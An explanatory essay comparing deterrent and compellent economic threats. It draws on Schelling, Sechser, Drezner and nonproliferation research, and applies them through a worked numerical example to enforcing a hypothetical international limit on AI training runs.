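# Economic threats to prevent a violation and to reverse one already completed

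## Threats to prevent and threats to reverse

Economic coercion is the attempt to change a state's behavior by cutting, or threatening to cut, its trade, access to money or supply of technology. The sender is the state or coalition that applies the pressure, and the target is the state it tries to influence. A sender can make its threat before or after the target does what the sender objects to. A long-standing view in the study of international relations is that a threat made beforehand is more likely to work.

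Suppose an international agreement forbids any state to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation, and one government prepares to do so anyway. The day before training starts, the other parties threaten to cut off its banks and stop selling it computer chips if it goes ahead. To comply, the government only has to use its computers for something else, and it can say it never meant to start. Now suppose instead that the other parties find out late, and the day after training ends they threaten the same measures unless the government deletes the model. The government must then destroy something it has paid for, and the other parties must find a way to know that no copy survives.

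The warning on the day before is a deterrent threat, a threat to impose a cost if the target does something it has not yet done. The demand on the day after is a compellent threat, a threat to impose a cost, or keep imposing it, until the target does, stops or undoes something.

### Who moves first, and by when

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguished the two kinds of threat by their timing and by who has to make the first move. In his example, a driver who stops his car across a road has done all he needs to do to block it, and any collision will be the other driver's decision. If the second driver wants the road cleared, he can threaten to ram the stationary car, but both drivers know that the decision to ram is still his. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this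 more active kind of threat compellence. To make it believable, he wrote, the second driver would have to drive so fast that he could no longer stop, while leaving the first driver time to pull away.

A compeller frequently has to begin the punishment and continue it until the target complies, because starting is often the only way to become committed to it. A deterrer threatens punishment only if the target commits the violation. It can threaten damage out of all proportion to what it protects, because it never has to carry out a threat that works. A compeller has to bear the consequences of its punishment until the target gives in. Schelling recalls a film pirate who holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is, then puts it away when his mate points out that a dead man cannot tell him.

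A deterrent threat also needs no deadline, since it is carried out only if the target crosses the line, whenever that happens. Schelling argues that a demand for action does need one, because otherwise the target has no reason to act today. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) assembled 210 episodes in which states demanded, under threat of force, that another state change the status quo. But explicit deadlines were rare, which he attributes to leaders wanting to keep their options open. He treats the usefulness of a deadline as a proposition to test and does not require one in his definition of a compellent threat.

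The two threats also differ in how clear the demand is. "Stop where you are" is simple, whereas "go back" raises the question of how far. A target told to go back must also wonder whether another demand will follow. In Schelling's example, a target that retreats a mile has to believe that the sender will not then try for a second mile. Any threat therefore needs an assurance, which is the sender's promise not to impose the threatened harm, or to lift it, if the target complies. A deterrer gives this assurance with almost no effort, because each day that the target holds back and suffers nothing confirms the promise. A compeller has to ask for trust in advance. In economic cases, the assurance usually concerns sanctions relief, meaning the lifting, suspension or waiver of sanctions in return for compliance.

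Compellence can still work, and one of Schelling's own examples is an economic threat. In June 1945, French forces under de Gaulle were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. But conditions strongly favoured the threat. The French depended entirely on those supplies, Truman's demand was clear, and withdrawing the troops could fully reverse the occupation.

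### Doing, stopping and undoing

A sender may demand that the target stop something under way, undo something already done, or do something new, such as admitting inspectors. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons rank similar aims by difficulty. Persuading an opponent to stop short of its goal is the easiest, persuading it to reverse what it has accomplished is harder, and securing a change in its government is harder still. They treat deterrence separately, as a response to an action that has not begun.

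A demand to stop an activity falls between deterrence and compellence. Schelling noted that it already has some of the character of compellence, because the question of "when" returns and the sender may have to act first. The question of "how much" may disappear, though, if the activity is discrete and well defined. For spy flights over a country's territory, the answer is "not at all". *When Is Coercion Successful?* (Bratton 2005) quotes an analysis of the demands made on Iraq over Kuwait that shows the same gradation. "Don't invade" is deterrence and a call to withdraw looks like compellence, while "Don't go further" involves both halting an action and preventing a future one. Even the call to withdraw contains a deterrent element, since it implies that Iraq must not come back.

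Once a violation has begun, senders most often choose between demanding a freeze, in which the target goes no further but keeps what it has, and a rollback, in which it gives up or dismantles what it has. The table shows what these demands look like in the fields where states have made them or might.

| Demand | Nuclear weapons | Territory | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not start | Do not test a bomb | Do not invade | Do not begin the run |
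| Stop (freeze) | Produce no more bomb material | Advance no further | Halt the run, or train no further models |
| Undo (rollback) | Dismantle the weapons | Withdraw | Delete the model |
| Do something new | Admit inspectors | Hold talks on the border | Open the data centres to inspection |

Scholars do not always classify these demands the same way. *Framing Compellent Strategies* (Treverton 2000) lists convincing would-be nuclear states not to test among the compellence tasks facing the United States, along with getting them to give up weapons or allow inspections. Under Schelling's definition, a warning not to test is deterrence if the state has never tested. Sechser separates deterrence from compellence by material facts. China's 1950 warning that American troops should not cross into North Korea is not compellent in his data, because no American forces had yet entered, although Washington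 had already approved the move. By the same rule, a warning is still deterrent if it arrives after a government has ordered a training run but before the run starts.

Material facts do not settle what the rightful status quo is. In the 1950s, American threats over Taiwan looked defensive from Washington, but critics whom Sechser cites pointed out that from Beijing they looked like an attempt to force China to accept the division of its country. A state that has never accepted a limit on AI training could take the same view of a threat meant to enforce one.

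The ambiguity gives an advantage to whoever moves quickly. In a fait accompli, one side takes a gain outright, and the other must accept it or take on the burden of reversing it. The taker can then be passive, like the driver who has stopped across the road. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet, called Imia by the Greeks and Kardak by the Turks, and each warned the other to drop its claim. Sechser does not count these warnings as compellent threats, because the seizure came first and the other side could comply by doing nothing.

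During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the burden of making the next move shifted between the two sides. The United States had warned against installing weapons in Cuba, and the Soviet Union installed them anyway. In Schelling's account, the missiles could then stay where they were, and President Kennedy had to make the next overt move. His naval blockade could not by itself remove the missiles, but it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence, because the ships were now in place and Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on or turn round.

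### What a training run leaves behind

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Specialised chips, often thousands of them, process a large body of text, images or other data and gradually adjust a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model on suitable machines.

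Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips would take around a week to reach the monitoring threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit.

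After a training run ends, a government has the model's weights, chips it can use for another run, and engineers who know how they did it. Some of these are easier to give up than others. The government can surrender or dismantle the chips while inspectors watch. It can also delete the weights, but deleting one copy does not show whether others exist. The engineers cannot unlearn what they learned.

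A forbidden run that finishes before anyone responds is therefore a completed violation, because its product already exists, like a bomb that a state has built and tested. Schelling wrote that where an act is once-for-all and cannot be withdrawn, "there is no second chance" for deterrence, whereas an aggressor whose move takes time may still change its mind when it meets resistance. A training run has something of both, since a sender that knows about the run can demand a halt while it is under way. Once the run finishes, it cannot be undone, and the sender can bargain only over what remains of it.

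The *International Agreement* accepts as much for models that predate its rules. It puts the number of models already above the 10²⁴ line at between 50 and 100 as of mid-2025, and concedes that nobody can prevent the use of those whose weights are openly available. It aims instead to prevent large modifications to such models through further training, which is a freeze in the terms above.

### How sanctions impose costs, and to what end

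In *International Economic Sanctions*, Iacoviello (2025) describes sanctions as the withdrawal of normal trade and financial relations to influence a target's behaviour. Trade sanctions block imports or exports. Financial sanctions freeze assets or shut a country's banks out of capital markets and payment systems, and technological sanctions withhold know-how and equipment such as advanced semiconductors. All three are meant to make a policy cost the target more than the policy is worth to it.

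Applying enough economic pressure to reverse a violation is difficult, because the sender also loses trade and the target looks for other suppliers. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's trade and credit but left out oil, the commodity that mattered most. The Italian government stockpiled goods, pushed for self-sufficiency and asked citizens to donate their gold wedding rings, and the League's members eventually gave up. The American and European measures against Iran in 2011–2012 were harder to evade, Iacoviello explains, because they blocked payments to Iran's central bank, which deterred buyers worldwide.

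After a completed violation, a sender may impose such costs for several reasons. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, distinguish sanctions that coerce a target to change its behaviour, constrain what it can do, or send a signal to it or to others. Applied to a forbidden model, coercion would mean pressing the government to delete it. Constraint would mean limiting the model's use, for instance by denying the government the chips it needs to run the model widely or to train a successor. Signalling would mean punishing the government to show third parties that the rule still holds, whether or not the government changes course (norm signalling). Schelling gave the same rationale for reprisals, which cannot undo the violation but can leave the violator with a net loss and so reduce the incentive next time.

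*Signal, constrain, and coerce*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, ties the effectiveness of sanctions to the balance among these aims, which can conflict. A sanction can constrain the target for as long as it lasts, which gives the sender a strong reason to keep it, but it can coerce the target only if the target expects it to end. Iacoviello sees little prospect that the United States will lift its restrictions on China's access to advanced chip-making technology, whatever China does, and argues that the drift towards indefinite sanctions undermines their coercive logic. A sender that wanted a forbidden model deleted would have to offer to restore the supplies that would let the target train another.

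### Belief and sufficiency

The claim to test is that a threat of sanctions prevents a violation more easily than it reverses a completed one. Sechser reports that scholars commonly hold the general form of this claim, that compellence is harder than deterrence, and Treverton adds that a government which has publicly committed itself loses face by backing down. The claim needs separate evidence on what Bratton calls credibility, whether the target believes the sender will carry out the threat, and persuasiveness, whether the threat matters enough to the target. A threat can have one without the other. Bratton observes that a threat of nuclear attack in a trade dispute would be very persuasive but not at all credible.

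Much of Schelling's argument concerns credibility. The compeller must move first, and the target doubts that it will. This doubt matters less for sanctions than for war, because a sender can impose sanctions at once and without bloodshed. A target that is already losing trade knows the sender is willing to act, though it still has to guess how long the sender will tolerate its own losses and whether it will lift the sanctions if the target complies. On the day before the run, by contrast, the government may doubt that the sender will ever impose sanctions.

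Sanctions that would persuade a government not to train a model may not persuade it to give up the model afterwards, because completing the run changes what the government stands to lose. Before the run, it weighs the sanctions against a model that may disappoint and that it hasn't fully paid for. Once the run is complete, it has spent the money and has a model that works.

A target government may defy a threat because it thinks the sender is bluffing, or because it believes the threat but judges that what it wants is worth the penalty. The two cases look alike from outside but call for different remedies. The sender has to show that it will act if the target doubts the threat, but if the target believes it and still defies it, the sender has to threaten more, offer something in return or ask for less.

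## Why undoing an act costs the target more than not doing it

A government has more to lose by giving up a forbidden project after finishing it than before, so reversing the project takes heavier sanctions than preventing it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the size of both differences.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is partway through a forbidden project, such as a bomb or a large training run. The finished capability is worth 10 to it, in arbitrary units, and finishing will cost another 4. The sender threatens sanctions that would cost the government 12. The government thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the sender will impose them if it finishes, and assumes it will face none if it stops.

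Going ahead would bring the government a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6 before sanctions, but it can expect to lose 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 to them, so it abstains. Any sanctions above 10 would have been enough, because at 10 the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which equals the net gain.

Now suppose the sender learned of the project too late to make a threat, and the government has finished it. The government has spent the 4, so complying no longer saves that amount. If it gives up the capability, it loses the full 10, plus 1 for dismantling, 2 for visible capitulation and 2 for the later demands it expects, for a total of 15.

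The government must also consider what it would get in return for complying. It sees a 0.9 chance that sanctions will stay on if it refuses, and a 0.3 chance that they will stay on even if it complies. The expected cost of sanctions is therefore 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 if it refuses and 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 if it complies. Compliance saves the government 7.2, which is less than half of what compliance costs, so it refuses. The sender would need sanctions above 25 to change its mind.

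A demand for a freeze would work better. If the government loses 5 by going no further, mostly the value of later bombs or models it will not build, the same sanctions are enough.

| Demand | Cost of complying | Pressure from sanctions of 12 | Target's response | Sanctions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not finish | 10 − 4 = 6 | 7.2 | Complies | Above 10 |
| Go no further (freeze) | 5 | 7.2 | Complies | Above 8.3 |
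| Give it up (rollback) | 10 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 15 | 7.2 | Refuses | Above 25 |

Let *S* be the cost of sanctions to the target, *B* the value of the capability and *K* the cost of finishing it. If the target expects sanctions with probability *p*, a deterrent threat works when *pS* is greater than *B* − *K*. After completion, let *q* be the chance that sanctions stay on if the target refuses to comply, and *r* the chance that the sender lifts them if it complies. A compellent threat then works when (*q* + *r* − 1)*S* is greater than *B* plus the costs of dismantling, capitulation and later demands. If *q* and *r* add up to 1 or less, no sanctions are heavy enough, because the target expects to suffer at least as much from them if it complies as if it refuses.

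The example uses a multiplier of 0.6 in both situations, so the rise from 10 to 25 comes entirely from the target's side. The largest part of the rise, 6.7, occurs because the target can no longer save the 4 by stopping. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. By the same reasoning, a project gets harder to stop as it nears completion. If 8 remained to be spent, stopping would sacrifice a net gain of only 2, and sanctions of about 3.3 would be enough to deter the target.

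### The price of giving way in public

The example puts the cost of visible capitulation at 2, but a real figure would depend on what the leader has said and who is listening. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the penalty a leader faces at home for backing down from a public commitment. They usually apply it to the side making the threat, since a leader who would be punished for bluffing is easier to believe. A target's leader who has promised never to surrender a weapon can face the same penalty. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that some scholars doubt whether audience costs work well as signals. This doubt matters less here, because the penalty weighs against compliance as long as the leader fears it.

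The threat itself may make it harder for the target to give way. In a series of survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that coercion can provoke people to resist more firmly, and suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and concern for reputation explain the reaction. In the worked example, each extra unit of sanctions adds 0.6 to the pressure on the target. If it also added 0.6 to the humiliation of yielding, heavier sanctions would not make the target more likely to yield.

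Leaders may also value the capability more than their citizens do. Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Optimal Compellence*, model a leader who draws a private benefit from keeping weapons, such as prestige or control over a restive population. The citizens want a deal with a benevolent sender, and they can try to overthrow a leader who refuses one. But they know less than he does about the sender's intentions, and disarming would endanger the country if the sender is hostile. If they conclude that he is protecting them, they rally behind him.

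This creates a problem for a sender that wants to press the leader and the population at once. Sanctions on the leader's assets give him a reason to settle, but they also bring his interests closer to those of the citizens, who then have less reason to remove him. In the model, the sender therefore does best by either putting the most pressure on the leader and sparing the economy, or hitting the economy hard and limiting the measures aimed at him. The first policy suits authoritarian countries, where uprisings seldom succeed.

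Baliga and Sjöström take part of their idea from Johan Galtung's study of the sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia. The prime minister cycled to work to show white citizens that he shared their hardship. Galtung described the attitude as "We would rather suffer at your hands than give in". Baliga and Sjöström's model reaches a similar result without assuming solidarity, since its citizens rally only when they have reason to think the leader's interests match their own.

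### Fear of the next demand

A target that yields once may seem likely to yield again. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) uses targets' fear of gaining this reputation to explain why strong states so often fail to coerce much weaker ones. The sender could compensate the target with a side payment or demand less, but Sechser argues that military strength makes senders more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation and offer too little.

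His main illustration is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. Finland refused, and the Soviet army invaded on 30 November. After more than three months of fighting, Finland ceded more territory than Stalin had first demanded, but the war had killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The Soviet threat was invasion, which could have ended Finland's independence. Trade sanctions rarely threaten so much, although a target government may still ask what the sender will want next.

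Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows how that question can make refusal rational. In the model, a coercer demands a share of something worth 1, and if the target refuses, the two sides fight over all of it. The coercer does not know whether the target is tough and would suffer little from fighting, or weak and would suffer a lot. A second dispute may follow.

Suppose the coercer has an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and fighting costs a weak target 0.3 and a tough one 0.1. A weak target expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from fighting, so in a single dispute it will concede up to 0.8. Suppose also that a second dispute may follow, worth half as much as the first after allowing for delay and the chance that it never happens. If the target resists in the first dispute, the coercer takes it for a tough one and demands 0.6 of the second prize instead of 0.8. That saves the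 target half of 0.2, or 0.1, so the most it will concede in the first dispute falls to 0.7. It will therefore fight over a demand of 0.75, which it would have accepted if it had known there would be no second dispute.

In this model, giving way does not damage a target's reputation if the coercer asks for so little that even a tough target would agree, because agreeing then does not show which type the target is. A demand for a freeze may have this advantage over a demand for rollback, provided that the target does not see the freeze as a first step towards rollback. In a later statistical study, *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, Sechser (2018) found that targets gave in more readily to military threats when they had less reason to expect future challenges.

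Treisman (2004) argues that concessions need not invite further threats. A state with limited resources and several possible opponents may use up in one fight what it needs to deter the others. Conceding to one can then leave it better able to resist the rest, and if even determined states would concede in that position, observers have no reason to see the concession as weakness. A government under sanctions faces a similar choice when it spends its foreign currency reserves to hold out. For such a government, the 2 assigned to later demands in the worked example should be smaller, and could even become a benefit of complying.

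### Losing something and never having it

Some scholars add a psychological reason, loss aversion, which is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A government would therefore feel the loss of a bomb it had built more strongly than the missed gain of one it never built. Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* lists loss aversion among many explanations for the failure of coercive threats.

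The effect of loss aversion on the sanctions needed depends on what the target regards as normal, because sanctions are also a loss. Suppose the government in the worked example counts every loss double. Before completion, it compares a forgone net gain of 6 with an expected loss from sanctions that now counts as 14.4, so deterrence becomes easier and sanctions above 5 are enough. After completion, giving up the capability and bearing the other costs counts as 30. If the government still regards its prosperity before sanctions as normal, sanctions also count double, and the sender needs sanctions of 25, as before. If it has grown used to sanctions, their removal counts only as an ordinary gain, and the sender needs sanctions of 50. On this reasoning, loss aversion weakens a compellent threat most when sanctions have lasted long enough for the target to adjust.

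The evidence that leaders behave this way is uncertain. Psychologists disagree about how general loss aversion is, and government decisions involve many people. Cebul and his co-authors cite research suggesting that policymaking elites are less prone than average citizens to a related tendency, gambling to avoid a loss. Loss aversion is also hard to detect in any one case, because a government that gives the loss of its weapon double weight and a government that has no more money to save by stopping will both refuse. In the worked example, the gap between the two kinds of threat is large even without loss aversion.

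### Whether the sender will keep its promise

The 0.7 chance that the sender lifts sanctions after compliance reflects the target's doubts about relief. Cebul and his co-authors try to explain what affects those doubts. They agree with Sechser that targets worry about future demands, but they offer a simpler reason for refusing. Even a target that isn't trying to look tough may believe that the sender will keep pressing whatever it does, so it would gain nothing by giving up what it has.

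In the theory of Cebul and his co-authors, power makes a sender's threats more believable and its promises less so. A powerful sender can carry out its threat at lower cost, but for the same reason it can easily make another demand after the target complies. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. Cebul and his co-authors argue that a powerful state can escape it by building a reputation for restraint, which means keeping its agreements and not exploiting those who complied.

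An online survey of 1,028 Americans, chosen to be nationally representative, tested the theory in March 2018. Respondents played a policy adviser in an imagined crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Japanese-administered Senkaku Islands, which China calls Diaoyu. The Chinese leader promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused.

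The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over the Paracel Islands, and others that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, how likely it was to do so if the United States conceded, and how firmly the United States should resist.

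- Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 on a five-point scale and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18.
- A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34 and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat.
- Respondents who read of that restraint were about 13% less willing to resist.
- Chinese superiority also reduced resistance overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

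The last result counts against the simple claim that powerful states fail because nobody trusts them. But Cebul and colleagues point out that the median respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. If the target already believes the threat, more power might mainly make the promise less believable.

Sanctions that are already in force come close to that situation. In the worked example, the target is 90% sure that they will continue if it refuses. Making it completely sure of this would reduce the sanctions needed from 25 to 21.4, while instead making it completely sure of relief if it complies would reduce them to 16.7. The sender therefore has more to gain from a more credible promise than from a more credible threat, although even a perfect promise would not make sanctions of 12 sufficient.

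The experiment is limited as evidence about governments because its respondents were members of the public, considering a military threat over islands that their own country did not own. Cebul and colleagues expect elites to reason in the same direction, since their work involves thinking about an opponent's next move, and a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers gave similar results. No respondent had to consider handing over a weapon that might itself be the best protection against a broken promise.

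### The sender's reasons to persist or give up

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that expecting future conflict makes a sender more willing to impose sanctions and a target less willing to concede. The sender will accept some harm to itself because weakening an adversary now will help it in later disputes. The target sees any concession as a double loss, first of the thing it gives up and then of bargaining strength in the next dispute. Allies expect fewer such disputes and care less about who gains from this one, so a sender seldom wants to sanction an ally but tends to get more when it does. Senders are therefore most willing to sanction the states that will concede least, which Drezner calls the sanctions paradox.

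He opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, United Nations sanctions cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war national product, but it kept all of Kuwait until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to stop and lost the election of June 1992. That August, Yitzhak Rabin's new government agreed to a freeze in return for the guarantees.

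The contrast fits the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of friendship. Iraq had to undo a conquest, whereas Israel only had to stop building settlements and could keep the ones it had. By the reasoning in the worked example, the American demand on Israel would have been easier to meet even if the United States and Israel had been adversaries.

The sender's calculation also changes once the violation is complete, because it now loses trade to the sanctions and has less to gain from them. Suppose preventing the capability would have been worth 8 to the sender, but removing it is worth only 5 because the target's engineers keep what they learned. If the sender sees a 0.4 chance that sanctions will succeed, its expected gain is 2. If the lost trade is worth 3, the sender has no reason to continue the sanctions just to remove the capability. It might still continue them to constrain the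 target or to warn other states, but importers and exporters at home will ask what their losses are achieving.

The target can make the same calculation. If it puts the chance of sanctions lasting at 0.6 rather than 0.9, the pressure on it falls from 7.2 to 3.6, too little to secure even the freeze. Sechser finds a military parallel in Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats*, in which Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi expected the United States to use limited force and then leave. Chamberlain blames the low cost of modern American warfare, which makes threats uninformative. Sechser replies that the targets correctly understood that Washington would not fight a long ground war, and in 2011 President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya.

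An adversary of the kind Drezner describes may not tire so easily, since it benefits from the target's weakness whether or not the target complies. But this makes its promise of relief harder to believe. If the target is 95% sure that sanctions will last without compliance and sees only a 30% chance of relief with it, the pressure is (0.95 − 0.70) × 12 = 3, which is even less than from the sender that tires.

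### When the order reverses

The claim that undoing is harder depends on the capability still being worth having. Weapons can fail in tests, and an AI model can be overtaken by better ones within months. If the finished capability in the worked example turns out to be worth 2 instead of 10, the target loses a total of 7 by giving it up, and sanctions of 12 are just enough. Even then, most of the loss comes from dismantling, capitulation and fear of later demands. A government may keep a nearly useless capability to avoid being seen surrendering it, and a sender can remove part of that loss by letting the government retire it quietly.

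Deterrence can also fail where compellence would succeed, if the target doubts the threat beforehand. A government that puts the chance of sanctions at 0.2 will go ahead unless they would cost it more than 30. Once the act is complete and the sender has imposed sanctions, a cost of 25 is enough to make the government reverse it, with the other numbers as before. Sanctions of 28 would therefore fail as a threat but succeed once imposed. In this example, compellence requires smaller sanctions than deterrence whenever the target puts the chance of sanctions below 0.24. A target could plausibly put it that low if the sender has a long record of empty warnings.

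The worked example also assumes that a state which abstains will face no sanctions, and the deterrent threat depends on the government believing this. If it thinks there is a 0.2 chance of sanctions even if it abstains, the threat adds only 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 to the cost of going ahead. That is less than the 6 it would gain, so it finishes the project. The threat fails to deter if the government thinks this chance is above 0.1.

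Cebul and colleagues cite a case in which this kind of doubt may have contributed to a war. American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea on 7 October 1950, and Washington tried to keep China out of the fighting with threats and with promises that it had no wider aims. According to Thomas Christensen, whose historical study they draw on, the crossing convinced Mao that war with the United States was coming whatever he did. He dismissed the promises, and China entered the war.

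## What the counts of sanctions and threats show

Researchers have counted hundreds of threats and sanctions, and in most of their counts coercion fails more often than it works. Few counts compare threats made before a violation with threats made after it. The closest thing to a direct test concerns nuclear weapons programmes.

### Nuclear programmes before and after they start

Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not halted programmes already under way. He attributes this deterrent effect to laws that Congress passed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The laws threatened to cut off support to states that took certain steps towards a bomb, so governments could know the penalty in advance. Those that depended more on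 the United States for trade, aid and security had more to lose.

Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The broad pattern fits the argument. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of his work, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

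Sanctions did much worse against programmes that already existed. Miller extended his research in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9*. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, takes a count of three successes in 22 cases, or 14%, from the book. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

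The low success rate of sanctions may only reflect which states end up under them, so it does not prove that undoing a violation is harder than refraining from one. Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on the United States so heavily that sanctions would stop them at any stage, and the other five would carry on at any stage. A credible threat deters the fifteen, the five go ahead, and all the sanctions imposed on them fail. Sanctions would then have succeeded in none of five cases, even though stopping later would have been no harder for any of the 20 governments than holding back at the start.

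Governments that misjudged the threat are therefore more informative. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before Congress acted, so they had little reason to expect sanctions, and both later gave way. Iraq and, at least for a time, Iran backed down after facing international sanctions that may have been broader than they expected. None of the four had built a bomb, so these cases show that some governments will abandon an unfinished programme under pressure, but not whether they would have given up a finished weapon.

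### Other explanations for the decline

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounce nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Fuhrmann asks whether it explains part of the decline that Miller credits to sanctions. In Miller's statistical models, ratifying the treaty and depending on the United States each reduced the odds that a state would pursue a bomb. But the treaty may also have influenced states that had not ratified it, an effect the models would not measure. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the American sanctions policy was not.

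Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Miller answers that export controls should have held back every state that wanted a bomb, but new programmes ceased only among countries firmly aligned with the United States. This reply is stronger because it explains which states changed as well as when. But alignment also brings protection, and a state with American troops on its soil has less need of its own bomb. Protection alone would not explain the timing, since the United States was already protecting South Korea and Taiwan when they began their programmes.

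The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as firm as the laws made it look. The Carter administration used waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme and gave the country military aid. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but maintains that the United States used sanctions far more after 1964 than before, including against allies.

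Macdonald's other objection, that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did, is harder to answer. A government may defy a threat it believes, or comply for other reasons. Miller concedes that he had little evidence from inside the governments. His results therefore cannot show how much of the deterrent effect came from making the threat more credible and how much from the size of the penalty.

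They may also depend on who makes the threat. Bell (2023) attributes the success of American nonproliferation policy partly to material power and partly to a domestic consensus that made American commitments credible over the long term. A loose coalition might lack both the power and the consensus.

### Sanctions imposed and sanctions threatened

Research on sanctions long concentrated on those that senders had actually imposed. The most influential count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, covered 116 cases in its 1990 edition and put the success rate at 34%, or about 40 cases. Robert Pape re-examined the same cases and found significant political concessions in only 4%, or about five.

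*When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* (Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, 2005) describes a case that shows how such gaps can arise. Britain and then the United Nations imposed sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia from 1965, and its government agreed to a settlement in December 1979. Hufbauer and his co-authors concluded that sanctions had contributed. Other scholars credit the guerrilla war and the loss of South African support, and still others argue that sanctions helped cause both.

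Hufbauer and his co-authors also found that sanctions work best when the sender's goals are limited, although later statistical studies cast doubt on the co-authors' results. A freeze is usually a more limited goal than a rollback, so the finding fits the argument that the target gives up more when it has to undo a violation.

A count of imposed sanctions leaves out every target that gave in before sanctions were imposed. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasons that a target which would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every incentive to do so at once, so most successes should come before sanctions begin. He examined American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection. Hovi and colleagues report that, among these disputes, the success rate was considerably higher in those that ended at the threat stage than in those where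 the United States imposed sanctions.

Drezner's result shows that compellent threats can work quickly in trade disputes, where giving way rarely endangers a government. A country that removes an existing trade barrier under threat has reversed a policy, even if the United States never had to impose sanctions. The result therefore does not mean that deterrence works better than compellence.

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset records both threatened and imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) analysed the 625 threats in the dataset that had the information they needed. They counted any full or partial concession by the target as a success.

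- Targets gave in to 134 of the 625 threats (21.4%).
- Senders carried out 285 of the 491 threats that failed (58%) and dropped the other 206.
- Targets gave in to 93 of the 285 sanctions imposed (32.6%).

If the 206 threats that senders dropped are excluded, targets gave in to 134 of the remaining 419, or 32%, almost exactly the rate for imposed sanctions. Imposed sanctions appear to work better only when the dropped threats are counted. Excluding them is a rough adjustment, because some of the successful threats may also have been bluffs. As Drezner expected, most of the 227 successes at either stage (59%) came before sanctions began, but a large minority came afterward.

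Threats over security succeeded less often than others. Morgan and Kobayashi group together demands to prevent military action, settle territorial disputes or stop weapons supplies to third parties. In their main model, when the sender expected sanctions to cost it little, the estimated success rate is about 11% for this group and 23% for the rest. The difference became less certain once they accounted for which kinds of dispute attract threats. Several of these demands aim to prevent something, so a preventive aim alone does not seem to make a threat work.

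### Military threats

Deterrence and compellence are easier to compare when states threaten force. Targets complied in full with 87 of the 210 military compellent threats that Sechser collected, or 41.4%. He compares this with two studies of extended deterrence, meaning threats to protect another state. Paul Huth found that such threats worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found that they worked 50% of the time among great powers.

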